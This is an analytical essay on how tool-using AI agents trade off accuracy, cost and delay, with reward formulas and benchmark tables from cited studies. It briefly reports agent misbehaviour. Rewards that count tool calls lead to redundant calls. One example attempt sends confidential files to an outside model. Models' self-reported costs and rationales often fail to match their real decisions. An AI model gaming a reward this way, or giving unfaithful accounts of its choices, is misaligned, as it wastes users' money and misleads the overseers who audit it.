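Attempt A made half the batch's highest number of local searches, a third of the highest number of Qwen calls and no Llama calls, so its reward is 0.50 + 0.33 + 0 = 0.83. It did what the employee asked with little work. Attempt B also kept everything on the server, but its reward is more than three times as high because it called the favored tools more often.

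C is the serious problem because it sent material to o3 twice and earned the same reward as B. Every number in the vector lies between 0 and 1, so the vector can favor a tool but can't penalize one. A 0 for o3 means that the user doesn't care how often the agent calls it, not that the user wants to avoid it. The reward may still reduce outside calls, because an agent that relies on local tools has less need for others. But an employee with confidential files needs a limit, and the simplest way to impose one is to take web search, o3-mini and o3 off the tool list.

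Rewarding the number of calls can also encourage useless ones. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding any tool call, useful or not, led to very high call rates and many redundant actions. Orchestrator-8B doesn't show this problem in ordinary use, where it makes about 8.2 calls per task, compared with 10.7 for GPT-5. Su and colleagues don't report how many it makes when the user favors particular tools, which is when the reward would encourage extra calls.

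### What the trained model achieved

Su and colleagues tested the trained model on Humanity's Last Exam, on FRAMES (questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles) and on τ²-Bench (simulated customer service). "Basic tools" are search, a code interpreter and functions such as looking up a flight. Cost and time are averages over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cents | Minutes |
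|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, basic tools and other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools and other models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B, basic tools and other models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The comparison with untrained Qwen3-8B best shows the effect of training, because both agents started as the same model and have the same tools. Training raised accuracy by 6.5 to 7.9 percentage points and cut the cost by two-thirds. A trained model with 1.7 billion parameters also beat untrained Qwen3-8B on all three benchmarks, at less than half the cost.

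The comparison with GPT-5 is less clear-cut. Orchestrator-8B calls GPT-5 about 1.6 times per task, so GPT-5 accounts for part of its success. In their abstract, Su and colleagues claim a "wide margin" over GPT-5 on FRAMES and τ²-Bench, but the gaps are 2.3 and 2.5 points. GPT-5's published τ²-Bench score, which they couldn't reproduce, is 84.2%, higher than Orchestrator-8B's. Orchestrator-8B's cost advantage is much larger and therefore more convincing.

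Orchestrator-8B also worked with models it hadn't seen in training, although its score on the exam fell to 22.0% and its cost rose to 34.8 cents. The other agents also did worse on the exam with these models, and the best of them scored 17.8%. With an unfamiliar price list, Orchestrator-8B's accuracy hardly changed and its cost fell to 7.5 cents. That doesn't show whether it adapted to the new prices, because the same calls may have cost less. On the project's web page, Su and colleagues say they haven't tested Orchestrator-8B on programming or web browsing, or trained an orchestrator with more than 8 billion parameters.

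### What the preference scores measure

Su and colleagues tested whether agents follow preferences by adding held-out instructions to the benchmark questions and scoring each agent against the matching vectors. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond better to prompts.

| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.3 | 43.2 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5 | 34.6 | 62.3 | 70.3 |
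| Claude Opus 4.1 | 40.2 | 63.4 | 73.5 |
| Orchestrator-8B | 46.7 | 68.4 | 79.5 |

Orchestrator-8B has the highest score on every benchmark. But failed tasks score zero here too, so an agent can score higher by solving more of them. Dividing each score by the agent's ordinary accuracy with the same tools roughly corrects for this. After the correction, GPT-5 scores higher than Orchestrator-8B on Humanity's Last Exam (1.63 to 1.26), FRAMES (1.08 to 0.90) and τ²-Bench (1.13 to 0.99). Orchestrator-8B's lead could therefore come from solving more tasks. The corrected scores don't prove that GPT-5 follows preferences better, because the added instructions may have changed its accuracy.

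The test also favors Orchestrator-8B because, unlike the other agents, it was trained on instructions from the same process that produced the held-out ones.

The formula for the cost part of the score has a more basic problem. It is

$$\frac{c_0}{\max(1, c)}$$

where $c$ is the tested agent's cost and $c_0$ is what untrained Qwen3-8B spent on the same task. The paper doesn't give the unit. Suppose $c_0$ is 28 cents, one agent spends 5 cents and another spends 50. In dollars, both costs are below 1, so the denominator is 1 for both agents and each gets 0.28. In cents, the scores are 5.6 and 0.56.

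Every agent in the main comparison averaged less than a dollar per question, so a formula in dollars would hardly ever distinguish a cheap agent from an expensive one. A formula in cents would, but the cheap agent's 5.6 would count for far more than a correct outcome, which can add at most 1. If the formula keeps the minus sign that the paper puts on cost during training, the denominator would always be 1, whatever the unit. The program that produced the scores may differ from the printed formula, but the printed formula can't show that agents respected a user's wish to save money.

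A smaller test in the longer version of the paper tells more about accuracy and cost. Su and colleagues gave Orchestrator-8B four instructions in words and measured what it did:

| Instruction, paraphrased | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance, ignore cost | 39.2% | 79.8% | 82.4% | 25.7 |
| Top performance, save occasionally | 37.7% | 77.5% | 80.8% | 16.4 |
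| Good performance, balance cost | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 |
| Reasonable performance, limited budget | 30.6% | 71.5% | 74.9% | 4.6 |

Accuracy and cost both fall at every step, as instructed. The third row is identical to the headline result, so that result is one point in a range the user can choose from. If the cost is again an average over the first two benchmarks, moving from the fourth instruction to the third costs about 81 cents per extra right answer, and moving from the third to the first costs about $5.89. Leaving delay aside, a user who values a right answer at $2 should therefore pick the third.

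The second instruction is never the best choice, however much a right answer is worth. Switching from the third instruction to the second costs $8.00 per extra right answer, while switching from the second to the first costs only $4.89. The differences are small enough that another run might change this result.

The test included no other model, so it can't show whether training was necessary. GPT-5 might have adjusted its spending just as well with prompting alone. The instructions also don't mention delay, and "limited budget" doesn't include a number, so an agent that spends 4.6 cents could be well within the user's budget or far over it.

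### Penalties for tool calls

Other training methods use a simpler reward that subtracts a penalty for each unnecessary tool call, but it is hard to decide which calls are unnecessary. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses synthetic tasks with a known solution and penalizes the agent only if it makes more than 1.5 times as many calls as the task needs. If a task needs four calls, the agent can make six without penalty. According to the paper, a penalty that starts at the fifth call would be too harsh on complex tasks, where an agent may need to explore. When a request needs no tools, the agent gets the full reward only if it makes no calls.

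Real tasks seldom come with a known solution. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, use the shortest successful attempt so far as the standard. Their efficiency reward is

$$r_{\text{tool}} = e^{-\alpha |N - N^*|}$$

where $N$ is the number of calls, $N^*$ is the fewest calls in any successful attempt at that task, and $\alpha$ sets how severe the penalty is. With $\alpha = 0.5$, one extra call reduces this reward from 1 to 0.61 and two reduce it to 0.37. The standard becomes stricter whenever the agent finds a shorter solution.

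In its final stage, the ParetoPO method also ranks attempts instead of relying only on a weighted sum. Attempts on the group's frontier of correctness and efficiency get the top rank, and the user's weights can only reorder attempts within a rank. The ranking keeps an attempt that is worse on both measures from overtaking a better one, but it can also put a wrong answer in the top rank. Suppose the shortest known solution takes one call, and every right answer in the current group took three. A wrong answer after one call is more efficient than any of them, so it shares their rank, whereas ToolOrchestra would give it no reward.

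Counting calls is also a poor way to measure cost when prices differ. A one-cent search and a 60-cent request to a stronger model each count as one call. Penalties on the number of calls are most useful when the tools cost about the same, or when the main goal is to stop an agent from repeating itself.

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty with a minimum accuracy. Training minimizes delay while keeping accuracy above the minimum, and adjusts the weight on accuracy according to how hard the minimum is to maintain. A developer may find it easier to say "at least 85% correct" than to guess a weight. The resulting weight is the rate at which delay would increase as the minimum is raised.

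### Training to a requested reasoning length

A developer can also train a model to reason for about as long as the user asks. Su and colleagues cite an example, *L1* (2025) by Aggarwal and Welleck, which uses reinforcement learning to control how long a reasoning model thinks. A simple version puts a target number of tokens in each prompt and varies it between tasks. The reward could be

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \alpha\,|n - n^*|$$

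where the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $n^*$ is the target. With a target of 2,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.0001$, a right answer after 3,000 tokens earns 0.90. A right answer after 500 earns 0.85, so the agent has a reason to keep going after it has solved an easy problem. If the user wants a maximum, the penalty should apply only to tokens above the target.

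This reward makes the length of the reasoning easier to predict than an effort setting does, but someone still has to convert the user's priority into a number of tokens. A user who says "quick answer" seldom knows whether 500 or 5,000 tokens would be right for the question. Like a cap on output tokens, a token target leaves out tool fees and waiting time.

In a related ToolOrchestra test, Su and colleagues prompted Orchestrator-8B for low, medium or high reasoning effort instead of giving it a numerical target. At these levels, it used about 12,400, 21,300 and 26,400 reasoning tokens, and its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was 32.8%, 37.1% and 38.9%. Token use varied less for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose effort level was set through their built-in settings. Words alone can therefore change how long a trained agent reasons, but a user couldn't have predicted the token count from the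 word "low".

### One model for every priority, or several

ToolOrchestra trains one model that takes the user's priority as input with each request. ParetoPO fixes the user's priority weights during training, so serving users with four different priorities would require training four models and sending each request to the right one.

A single model is cheaper to train and run than several, and it can handle priorities between those it practiced. But it may learn one compromise and apply it to everyone, much as one coding agent in the Calibrate-Then-Act experiment always tested first. Varying the priorities during training doesn't guarantee that the model will respond to them, so the developer has to check, for example by giving it the same tasks with opposite instructions.

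Separate models avoid this failure because each has only one priority to learn. They are less flexible, however, because habits from training can outlast the reward that produced them. In the visual reasoning experiment, an early training stage rewarded tool use and a later stage didn't. In the later stage, the model still made about three to five tool calls per question, while a model that skipped the early stage made about one. A model trained to be thorough may likewise keep checking after a user asks it to hurry.

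Su and colleagues don't compare their single model with separate models trained for each instruction, so the choice between the two approaches depends mainly on how the developer will use the agent. A company that processes insurance claims under one fixed policy can train a model for that policy and test it thoroughly. A general assistant's users change their priorities from one request to the next, so it needs either a single model that responds to those priorities or a way to apply the user's weights outside the model.

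## What explicit priorities make predictable and open to inspection

If a developer applies the user's weights in ordinary code outside the model, anyone can read the rule for making the trade-off. Whether this makes the agent predictable and transparent depends on what those words mean. They can mean that an observer can predict the agent's next action, predict how its behavior will shift when the user changes a priority, or find out afterwards why it took an action.

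Predicting the next action requires the most information. In the four-option menu, an agent with $V = \$1$ and $w = \$0.002$ searches once. If it believed its memory was 90% reliable on this question instead of 70%, it would answer immediately. An observer who knows the weights but not the agent's estimates can't tell whether it will search or answer, and agents usually form their estimates during the task.

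A simple enough rule avoids this problem. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train policies that are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of questions about the situation. An observer who sees the same situation can follow the branches to the same action. Their method shows users pairs of trees, learns how much weight each user gives to features such as size or fairness, and generates new trees to match. They tested it in two environments with simulated users. The approach is better suited to narrow, repetitive decisions than to web tasks, because a short series of questions can't cover everything an agent might encounter on the web.

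Predicting the direction of a shift requires much less. Suppose an agent scores each option as $q - \lambda c$, where $q$ is the value of the expected result, $c$ is the cost and $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. It chooses option $x$ at weight $\lambda_1$ and option $y$ at a higher weight $\lambda_2$. Each choice must have scored at least as well as the other at the time:

$$q_x - \lambda_1 c_x \ge q_y - \lambda_1 c_y \qquad\qquad q_y - \lambda_2 c_y \ge q_x - \lambda_2 c_x$$

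Adding the two inequalities cancels the values of $q$ and leaves

$$(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(c_x - c_y) \ge 0$$

Since $\lambda_2$ is larger than $\lambda_1$, $y$ can't cost more than $x$. This holds even if the observer doesn't know the agent's estimates and the estimates are inaccurate, as long as they stay the same when the weight changes. The result doesn't show how much spending will fall.

It also applies only to choices between complete plans. Suppose an agent that looks one step ahead can buy a 10-cent report that adds 30 percentage points of accuracy or a 6-cent database lookup that adds 20. If a right answer is worth $1, the agent buys the report, and a lookup would then add nothing. If a right answer is worth only 35 cents, the agent buys the lookup. A second lookup would add another 18 points, so the agent buys that too and spends 12 cents instead of 10, even though the user cares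 more about saving money in this case.

Explaining an action afterwards requires a record of the options the agent compared, its estimates for each, and the weights it used. The explanation can be correct even if the estimates were wrong.

### Consistency tests for a single agent

An agent that applies one set of weights has to behave in certain ways, so an observer can test it without seeing its rule or knowing the right answers to its tasks.

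Raising the weight on cost shouldn't raise expected spending. Costs vary between runs, so an observer checking this has to repeat each task at both the old and new weights and compare average costs.

The agent also shouldn't choose an option when another is more accurate, faster and cheaper. The comparison should use the agent's own estimates, because an agent that picks a worse option after estimating badly may still be applying its weights correctly. An unmeasured factor, such as privacy, could also justify choosing an option that is worse on all three measures.

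Restating a priority without changing its meaning should not change the agent's choice. This test works best with numbers, because a delay cost of $7.20 an hour is exactly 0.2 cents a second, whereas "quick" and "urgent" may mean different things. Listing cost before speed shouldn't change the choice either, though it did for the agent in the word-order experiment.

Finally, the agent's choices from different menus should fit one set of weights. If delay costs $0.002 a second, an agent that chooses B from a menu of A, B and C values a right answer at between $0.60 and $9.70. If it then chooses D when offered only B and D, it would have to value a right answer at more than $21.50, so no single $V$ fits both choices.

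An agent that always answers from memory would pass all four tests, because its spending never rises, no other option is cheaper or faster, rewording has no effect, and a very low $V$ explains every choice. The tests can therefore show that an agent is inconsistent, but passing them doesn't show that it follows the user's priority.

### Afriat's theorem

Economists call this way of inferring preferences from choices "revealed preference". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it from Paul Samuelson's 1938 work to Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem and Hal Varian's 1982 testing procedures. Afriat's theorem concerns a buyer who repeatedly divides a budget between goods as prices change.

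Suppose an agent has 10 cents to spend on searches and checks. When a search costs one cent and a check costs two, it buys two searches and four checks. When the prices are reversed, it buys four searches and two checks. Each time, it could have bought the other combination for eight cents, which suggests that it preferred the one it chose. No stable preference for more searches and checks explains both purchases.

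Contradictions can also form a longer chain, in which a buyer prefers one bundle to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Afriat proved that if a set of choices contains neither kind of contradiction, some stable utility function explains all the choices. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that no further test of the same choices could then show that the buyer is irrational in this sense.

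The critical cost efficiency index is a standard measure of how inconsistent choices are. It is the fraction to which the observer must shrink the budgets used in the comparisons before the contradictions disappear. In the example, a bundle that costs eight cents no longer counts as affordable once the 10-cent budget shrinks below eight, so the index is 0.8. A score of 1 normally means no contradictions.

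The test based on Afriat's theorem is more lenient than the test with fixed weights because it allows the utility function to curve. For instance, an agent might value a second search less than the first. An agent can also pass with any objective, including one the user would hate, and Andrews stresses that consistent choices can serve a terrible goal.

### How language models do on such tests

Andrews's survey describes an experiment, published by Chen and co-authors in 2023, in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets in four areas, including food and financial risk. Its average consistency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people achieve in comparable experiments. But each problem had only two goods and the experiment used relatively few budgets, which limited the opportunities for the model's choices to contradict each other. The survey also describes a 2025 experiment by Wen, which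 found that giving a model a role such as "economist" made its choices substantially less consistent.

Newer models do worse when the test requires exact amounts of money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a user and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. They asked for the most the user would pay for an item. They also showed two offers with prices and asked how much one price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. If a user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost $250, the second must become $100 cheaper to be as attractive as the first.

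All six models gave inconsistent answers. Even with the best-fitting value for every item, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. The two kinds of question favored opposite offers in six of 48 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8 and in one for GPT-5.5. An agent that asks a model what a right answer is worth to the user could therefore get a different $V$, and sometimes make a different choice, depending on how it phrases the question. People are inconsistent about such amounts too, and Ford and colleagues didn't test people, so the models may be no less consistent than users.

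Tests of spending give mixed results. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave models 500 questions and a $10,000 budget, then varied the price of a web search. When the prompt stated how many searches the model could still afford, most models searched less as the price rose but still tended to exceed the budget. When the models had to work out that number from the price and their past searches, none of them controlled their spending.

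Models also vary widely in how strongly they respond to prices. *PriceBench* (2026) estimates price coefficients for booking agents that range from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. In a standard choice model, doubling an option's price would divide the odds of choosing it by about 130 for GPT-5.4 and by 1.3 for Qwen3. For ten of 21 models, a fixed discount had the same effect on cheap and expensive options, as a weighted sum predicts. Ten others responded to percentage discounts, and one fitted both patterns equally well. An observer who assumed that every agent used a weighted sum would therefore often misjudge the size of the response.

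Changing the form of a task can stop agents from responding to price at all. *AllocBench* (2026) has agents decide whether to build a tool for a class of tasks as the price of building rises. When they didn't have to write the tool's code, the rate at which they built it as soon as they saw a new class fell from 14–35% to 1–6%, but when they had to write the code, the rate stayed between 85% and 100%. Performance also depends on the user's communication style. In *COMPASS* (2025), GPT-5's performance varied least across nine styles, while open models and several other leading models varied more.

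In one of Wu and colleagues' results, a model seems to have chosen a clearly worse option. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.18 on a set of arithmetic word problems without a calculator. When it could choose whether to use one, it did so 97% of the time and scored 0.02. It took extra steps and got worse answers, probably because it greatly overestimated how well it could use the tool.

### Recovering the weights a model uses

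An observer can also estimate how much weight an agent gives each priority from its choices. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measures, for everyday requests, how much money a model requires before it accepts an inconvenience for its user, such as a delay. For a delay, that amount is the price the model implicitly puts on the user's time.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model adopts the weights a user states for different outcomes. In four medical tasks, each model estimated the probability of a disease and separately chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then calculated which relative weights on a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral best explained the choices. For example, if a missed disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, a model that can't defer should diagnose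 whenever the probability is above one in six.

When the prompt stated these costs, the models' implied costs usually moved in the right direction, though some moved too little and others too much. GPT-5's implied costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings at high reasoning effort and 25% at minimal effort. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may follow stated costs more closely.

The researchers also predicted how much each prompt would improve the decisions. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement when they assumed the model would adopt the stated costs, and 0.91 when they used the costs the model seemed to have adopted. The second figure is inflated because the researchers derived those costs from the decisions they were predicting. Stating costs therefore gives an observer a moderately good idea of what will change, and most of the remaining error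 comes from the model applying different costs. Code that applies the stated costs directly would remove that source of error.

### Utility-guided orchestration

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, built an agent of this kind. At each step, a controller chooses one of five actions: respond, retrieve evidence, call another tool, verify, or stop. It gives each action $a$ in situation $s$ a score,

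$$U(a \mid s) = \text{Gain} - \lambda_1\,\text{StepCost} - \lambda_2\,\text{Uncertainty} - \lambda_3\,\text{Redundancy}$$

and takes the action with the highest score. Gain is how much the action should help, step cost is a rough stand-in for time and money, uncertainty reflects doubt about whether the evidence is sufficient, and redundancy is similarity to earlier actions. The model estimates these signals in response to a prompt, and the program limits each estimate to between 0 and 1. It can log every score along with its components.

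The researchers tested the controller on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles. They compared it with fixed workflows and with ReAct, a free-form loop in which the model reasons, calls tools and decides when to stop. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

| Method | F1 | Tokens per question | Time compared with ReAct |
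|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.072 | 93 | 0.2 |
| Fixed workflow, one search | 0.163 | 451 | 0.8 |
| Fixed workflow, two searches | 0.170 | 514 | 1.6 |
| ReAct | 0.266 | 547 | 1.0 |
| Controller | 0.236 | 1,294 | 2.0 |
| Controller, stricter about repetition | 0.237 | 1,157 | 2.4 |

ReAct is more accurate than the controller, uses less than half as many tokens and takes half the time, so it is the better choice on this test under any weighting of accuracy, speed and cost. The abstract reports a token reduction of up to 10.6%, but that figure compares the last two rows, which are both versions of the controller. The version that saves tokens still uses more than twice as many as ReAct, and it takes 18% longer than the ordinary controller because it has to compare the meanings of actions.

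Removing parts of the score shows that they restrain the agent. Without the gain term, it used 2,717 tokens and reached an F1 of 0.262. Removing its ability to stop produced exactly the same figures, so in both cases it probably continued until the step limit. Removing the uncertainty or redundancy term also increased both token use and F1.

The evidence that an operator can steer the controller is weaker. When the researchers made the cost term depend on tokens instead of steps, token use rose from 1,294 to 1,309. Making the cost term depend on delay increased the running time by about 1%. These differences could easily be noise. The paper doesn't report the simplest consistency test: raising $\lambda_1$ while leaving everything else unchanged, to see whether resource use falls.

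### What a decision log proves

The paper uses the question "Which university did the founder of SpaceX attend?" Suppose the first search has identified Elon Musk, and the controller logs these hypothetical figures for three of its actions, with all three weights at 0.5:

| Action | Gain | Step cost | Uncertainty | Redundancy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.40** |
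| Respond | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.15 |
| Verify | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.10 |

The log shows that the agent searched again because retrieval had the highest score. An observer can also work out from it that the agent would have responded instead if the cost weight had been above 1.75.

But the log doesn't show why the model estimated the gain at 0.7, or whether another search was worthwhile. If the model could answer correctly where Musk studied without searching, the true gain was close to zero. Wu and colleagues found many such cases by running the same questions with and without a search. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, described 150 of 500 topics well from memory, and searching made its answer worse on 32% of those. When asked about "Sky Blue" without a search, it described the color accurately. After a search, it wrote mostly about Coventry City, a football club with that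 nickname, and its factuality score fell from 1 to 0.58.

The estimates in Liu and colleagues' controller appear to be poor. Estimated gain had a correlation of 0.15 with the F1 of the final answer, which accounts for about 2% of the variation, and estimated uncertainty had a correlation of 0.01. Final quality is an imperfect test of the gain estimates, because a search can help a lot on a hard question and still leave a bad answer. A better test would compare the estimated gain with the measured improvement from each action. Until someone does that, people can read the controller's decisions in the log, but they can't rule out that those decisions are based on little more than guesses.

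### Logs and after-the-fact rationales

A developer could instead ask the agent to explain its choice. The explanation might be easier to read than a table of scores, but it may not describe what determined the choice, because the model writes it after acting. Yamin and colleagues tested a related kind of self-report by asking models what costs they would use for a decision. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched those implied by its stated costs, and how often they matched those implied by costs estimated from its choices.

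| Model | Match with self-reported costs | Match with costs estimated from choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

Picking one of the three actions at random would match a third of the time, so GPT-5's self-report at minimal effort was worse than chance. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general helped little and made DeepSeek R1's reports less accurate. The costs in the last column have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. In some settings, the models also deferred almost every time, which makes their choices easy to fit.

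A log of scores is better evidence of why an agent acted than a rationale is, because the program used the scores to choose the action. An auditor can change a score, run the rule again and confirm that the action changes as expected. This check covers only the final calculation. The scores themselves are self-reports, and a model that tends to search may assign searching a high gain, which would justify the choice after the fact just as a rationale could.

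Even so, the developer can check that column against results and replace it without changing the user's weights. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict when a model needed help. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched when left to decide for itself, but when the classifier decided, it searched on 73% of topics and its factuality score rose from 0.70 to 0.79.

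The same method lowered Mistral's score on arithmetic word problems from 0.51 to 0.43. The classifier predicts whether the model needs help but not whether the calculator will help, and Mistral often did worse with the calculator than without it. A developer who logged need and benefit separately, rather than only the final score, could see which estimate to fix.

### Does a fixed rule lose the flexibility of judgment?

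A model deciding freely can take into account things that a formula leaves out, such as that two sources copied the same press release, or that a slow tool is the only one covering the right year. ReAct's result supports this objection to using a formula, since the free-form loop beat an explicit rule on every measure.

The usual reply is that the model can use its judgment to make the estimates while the rule makes the tradeoff. A model that notices the copied press release can lower its estimate of how much the second source would add, and the code can then apply the weights the user gave to time and money. The model can also propose actions that the developer didn't list, and the only decision it gives up is how much the user's money is worth.

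Yamin and colleagues' results suggest that this division of labor is sensible. When the prompt included the model's own earlier probability estimate, 85% to 100% of decisions fitted a single set of penalties, compared with 61% to 82% without it. Including the estimate was meant to change only the models' beliefs, but it also changed the priorities implied by their decisions. They acted as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. Code avoids this problem because it can use a new probability without changing the weights.

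The division works only if the estimates don't already include the trade-off. A model told that the user is in a hurry might lower its estimate of the gain from every search, and the rule would then count the delay twice by subtracting a penalty for it. Asking for estimates before showing the model the user's priorities reduces this risk. Yamin and colleagues found that probabilities measured the model's beliefs more reliably when the prompt didn't mention costs, although probabilities from both kinds of prompt led to similar estimates of the model's weights.

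ReAct is the better choice for someone who only wants an answer to a HotpotQA question. A company that must justify each paid database query to a client has more reason to use a logged rule, but it should first compare the model's gain estimates with measured improvements on its own tasks. If the estimates are no more accurate than those in Liu and colleagues' test, a free-form agent with an enforced spending cap would probably serve the client better.

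## Measuring whether an agent follows the stated trade-off

A client can judge whether an agent followed a stated trade-off from its results, without a log of its decisions. An accuracy table alone isn't enough, because it leaves out the time and money spent and the trade-off the user stated.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tests 16 models on 555 simulated business tasks, such as transferring money between accounts. (CRM, or customer relationship management, software tracks a company's customers and orders.) An agent succeeds only if it passes every check for the task, which can cover its actions, its replies and the final state of the records. In one failed run, the replies and the order of actions looked right, but the agent had processed a $15.50 checkout twice, and the error showed only in the customer's doubled loyalty points.

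| Model | Success, first run | Success, mean of three runs | Cost of the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | 85.5% | $16.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.7% | 83.3% | $191.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.3% | 80.3% | $72.41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.3% | 82.8% | $92.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 81.7% | $106.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.7% | 80.1% | $4.77 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 63.1% | $2.14 |

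Among the 13 models with a published price, the most expensive cost 89 times as much as the cheapest, and cost didn't correspond to rank. Three models tied exactly in the first run, but the most expensive of the three cost almost 50% more than the cheapest.

### Frontier plots and scores in money

Only three of the 13 priced models are on the frontier when success is plotted against cost: GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 is not on it, despite coming second, because Gemini was more accurate at about a twelfth of the cost.

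*EEGAgentBench* (2026) compares 19 models on the analysis of brain recordings. In its plot of score against cost, the last step along the frontier raises the overall score from 0.530 to 0.631 and the cost from $93.80 to $723.90. Whether the higher score is worth the extra cost depends on the user's priorities, which the plot doesn't include. The plot also leaves out delay, and its averages don't show how much the cost varies from task to task.

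The models can be compared in money by averaging $Vp - c - wt$ over the tasks. In the first run of CRM-Agent-Bench, Luna completed 91 more tasks than GPT-4.1 Nano for an extra $2.63, or about three cents each. Gemini completed 16 more than Luna for an extra $11.35, or 71 cents each. If delay costs nothing ($w = 0$), Luna is therefore the best choice when a completed task is worth between three and 71 cents ($V$), Gemini is best above that, and Opus is not the best choice at any value.

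The 71-cent threshold is fragile because it depends on Gemini's lead of only 16 tasks over Luna. Averaged over three runs, the lead is 30 tasks, which would lower the threshold to about 38 cents if the costs stayed the same. A single $V$ also doesn't account for some failures doing more harm than others.

### How the price of an error changes the ranking

Zellinger and Thomson proposed ranking models this way in 2025. Each answer earns a reward of

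$$r = -(C + \lambda_L L + \lambda_E \mathbf{1}_E)$$

where $C$ is the cost in dollars, $L$ the delay, $\lambda_L$ the price of delay and $\lambda_E$ the price of an error. The last factor is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With $\lambda_E = V$ and $\lambda_L = w$, this ranks models exactly as the weighted sum does.

One study compared three reasoning models with three models that had no separate reasoning stage, using 500 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. When delay cost nothing, they were the better choice if an error cost more than 20 cents, according to the study's detailed results, or one cent, according to its abstract. When delay cost up to $5 a minute, the threshold was about $10. At $10 a minute, it was $100 in the detailed results and $10 in the introduction.

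These contradictions make the exact thresholds unreliable. The 20-cent figure also averages all the models in each group, whereas a user would pick the best one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rankings are outdated.

Someone also has to put a price on an error. Zellinger and Thomson use about $1,000 for an error in medical diagnosis, but their calculation from malpractice payouts gives $333. Payouts also leave out the harm to patients who never sue. For office work, *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) is a more direct starting point because it gives each task's estimated market price and the time a junior worker needs to do it without AI. These figures indicate what a finished task is worth but don't measure the damage a wrong one does.

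When the price is uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson recommend finding the best model for a range of prices. If the same model is best from $10 to $1,000, the disagreement over whether the price is $333 or $1,000 doesn't affect the choice.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, apply a newer version of this idea that gives each question its own price of error. Half of their 15,000 questions have a verifiable answer, and the other half call for a refusal, for instance because information is missing. A right answer or an appropriate refusal earns 1 point. A wrong answer to question $i$ loses $L_i$ points, and refusing an answerable question loses $C_R$, normally 2. A model facing an answerable question should therefore answer when its chance of being right is at least

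$$\frac{L_i - C_R}{1 + L_i}$$

For an error that costs 4 points, the threshold is 40%. For one that costs 10, it is 73%.

Among 20 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 answered almost the same share of answerable questions correctly, 60.6% and 60.5%, but their utility scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.82 and 0.75. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% correctly and the older GPT-5 answered 60.8%, but Sol's utility score was slightly lower because it attempted more of the questions that it should have refused.

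The ranking also depends on the penalty for refusing, $C_R$. It stayed fairly stable when $C_R$ was between 0.5 and 4, began to change noticeably at 8 and changed substantially from 16. Language models set the penalty for each error by picking, from groups of four questions, the ones where an error would be most and least serious. On 1,500 questions, their ranking of seriousness had a correlation of 0.71 with one from 25 people. The score doesn't include delay or spending, so it covers only part of the trade-off.

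### Regret and cap violations

Regret measures how much the user loses because the agent didn't make the best available choice:

$$\text{regret} = \max_a U(a) - U(\text{chosen action})$$

Both terms use the user's own weights. In the four-option menu, with delay at $0.002 a second, an agent that searches once causes no regret for a user who values a right answer at $1. For a user who values it at $20, the same search causes $1.03 of regret, because using the stronger model would have been better.

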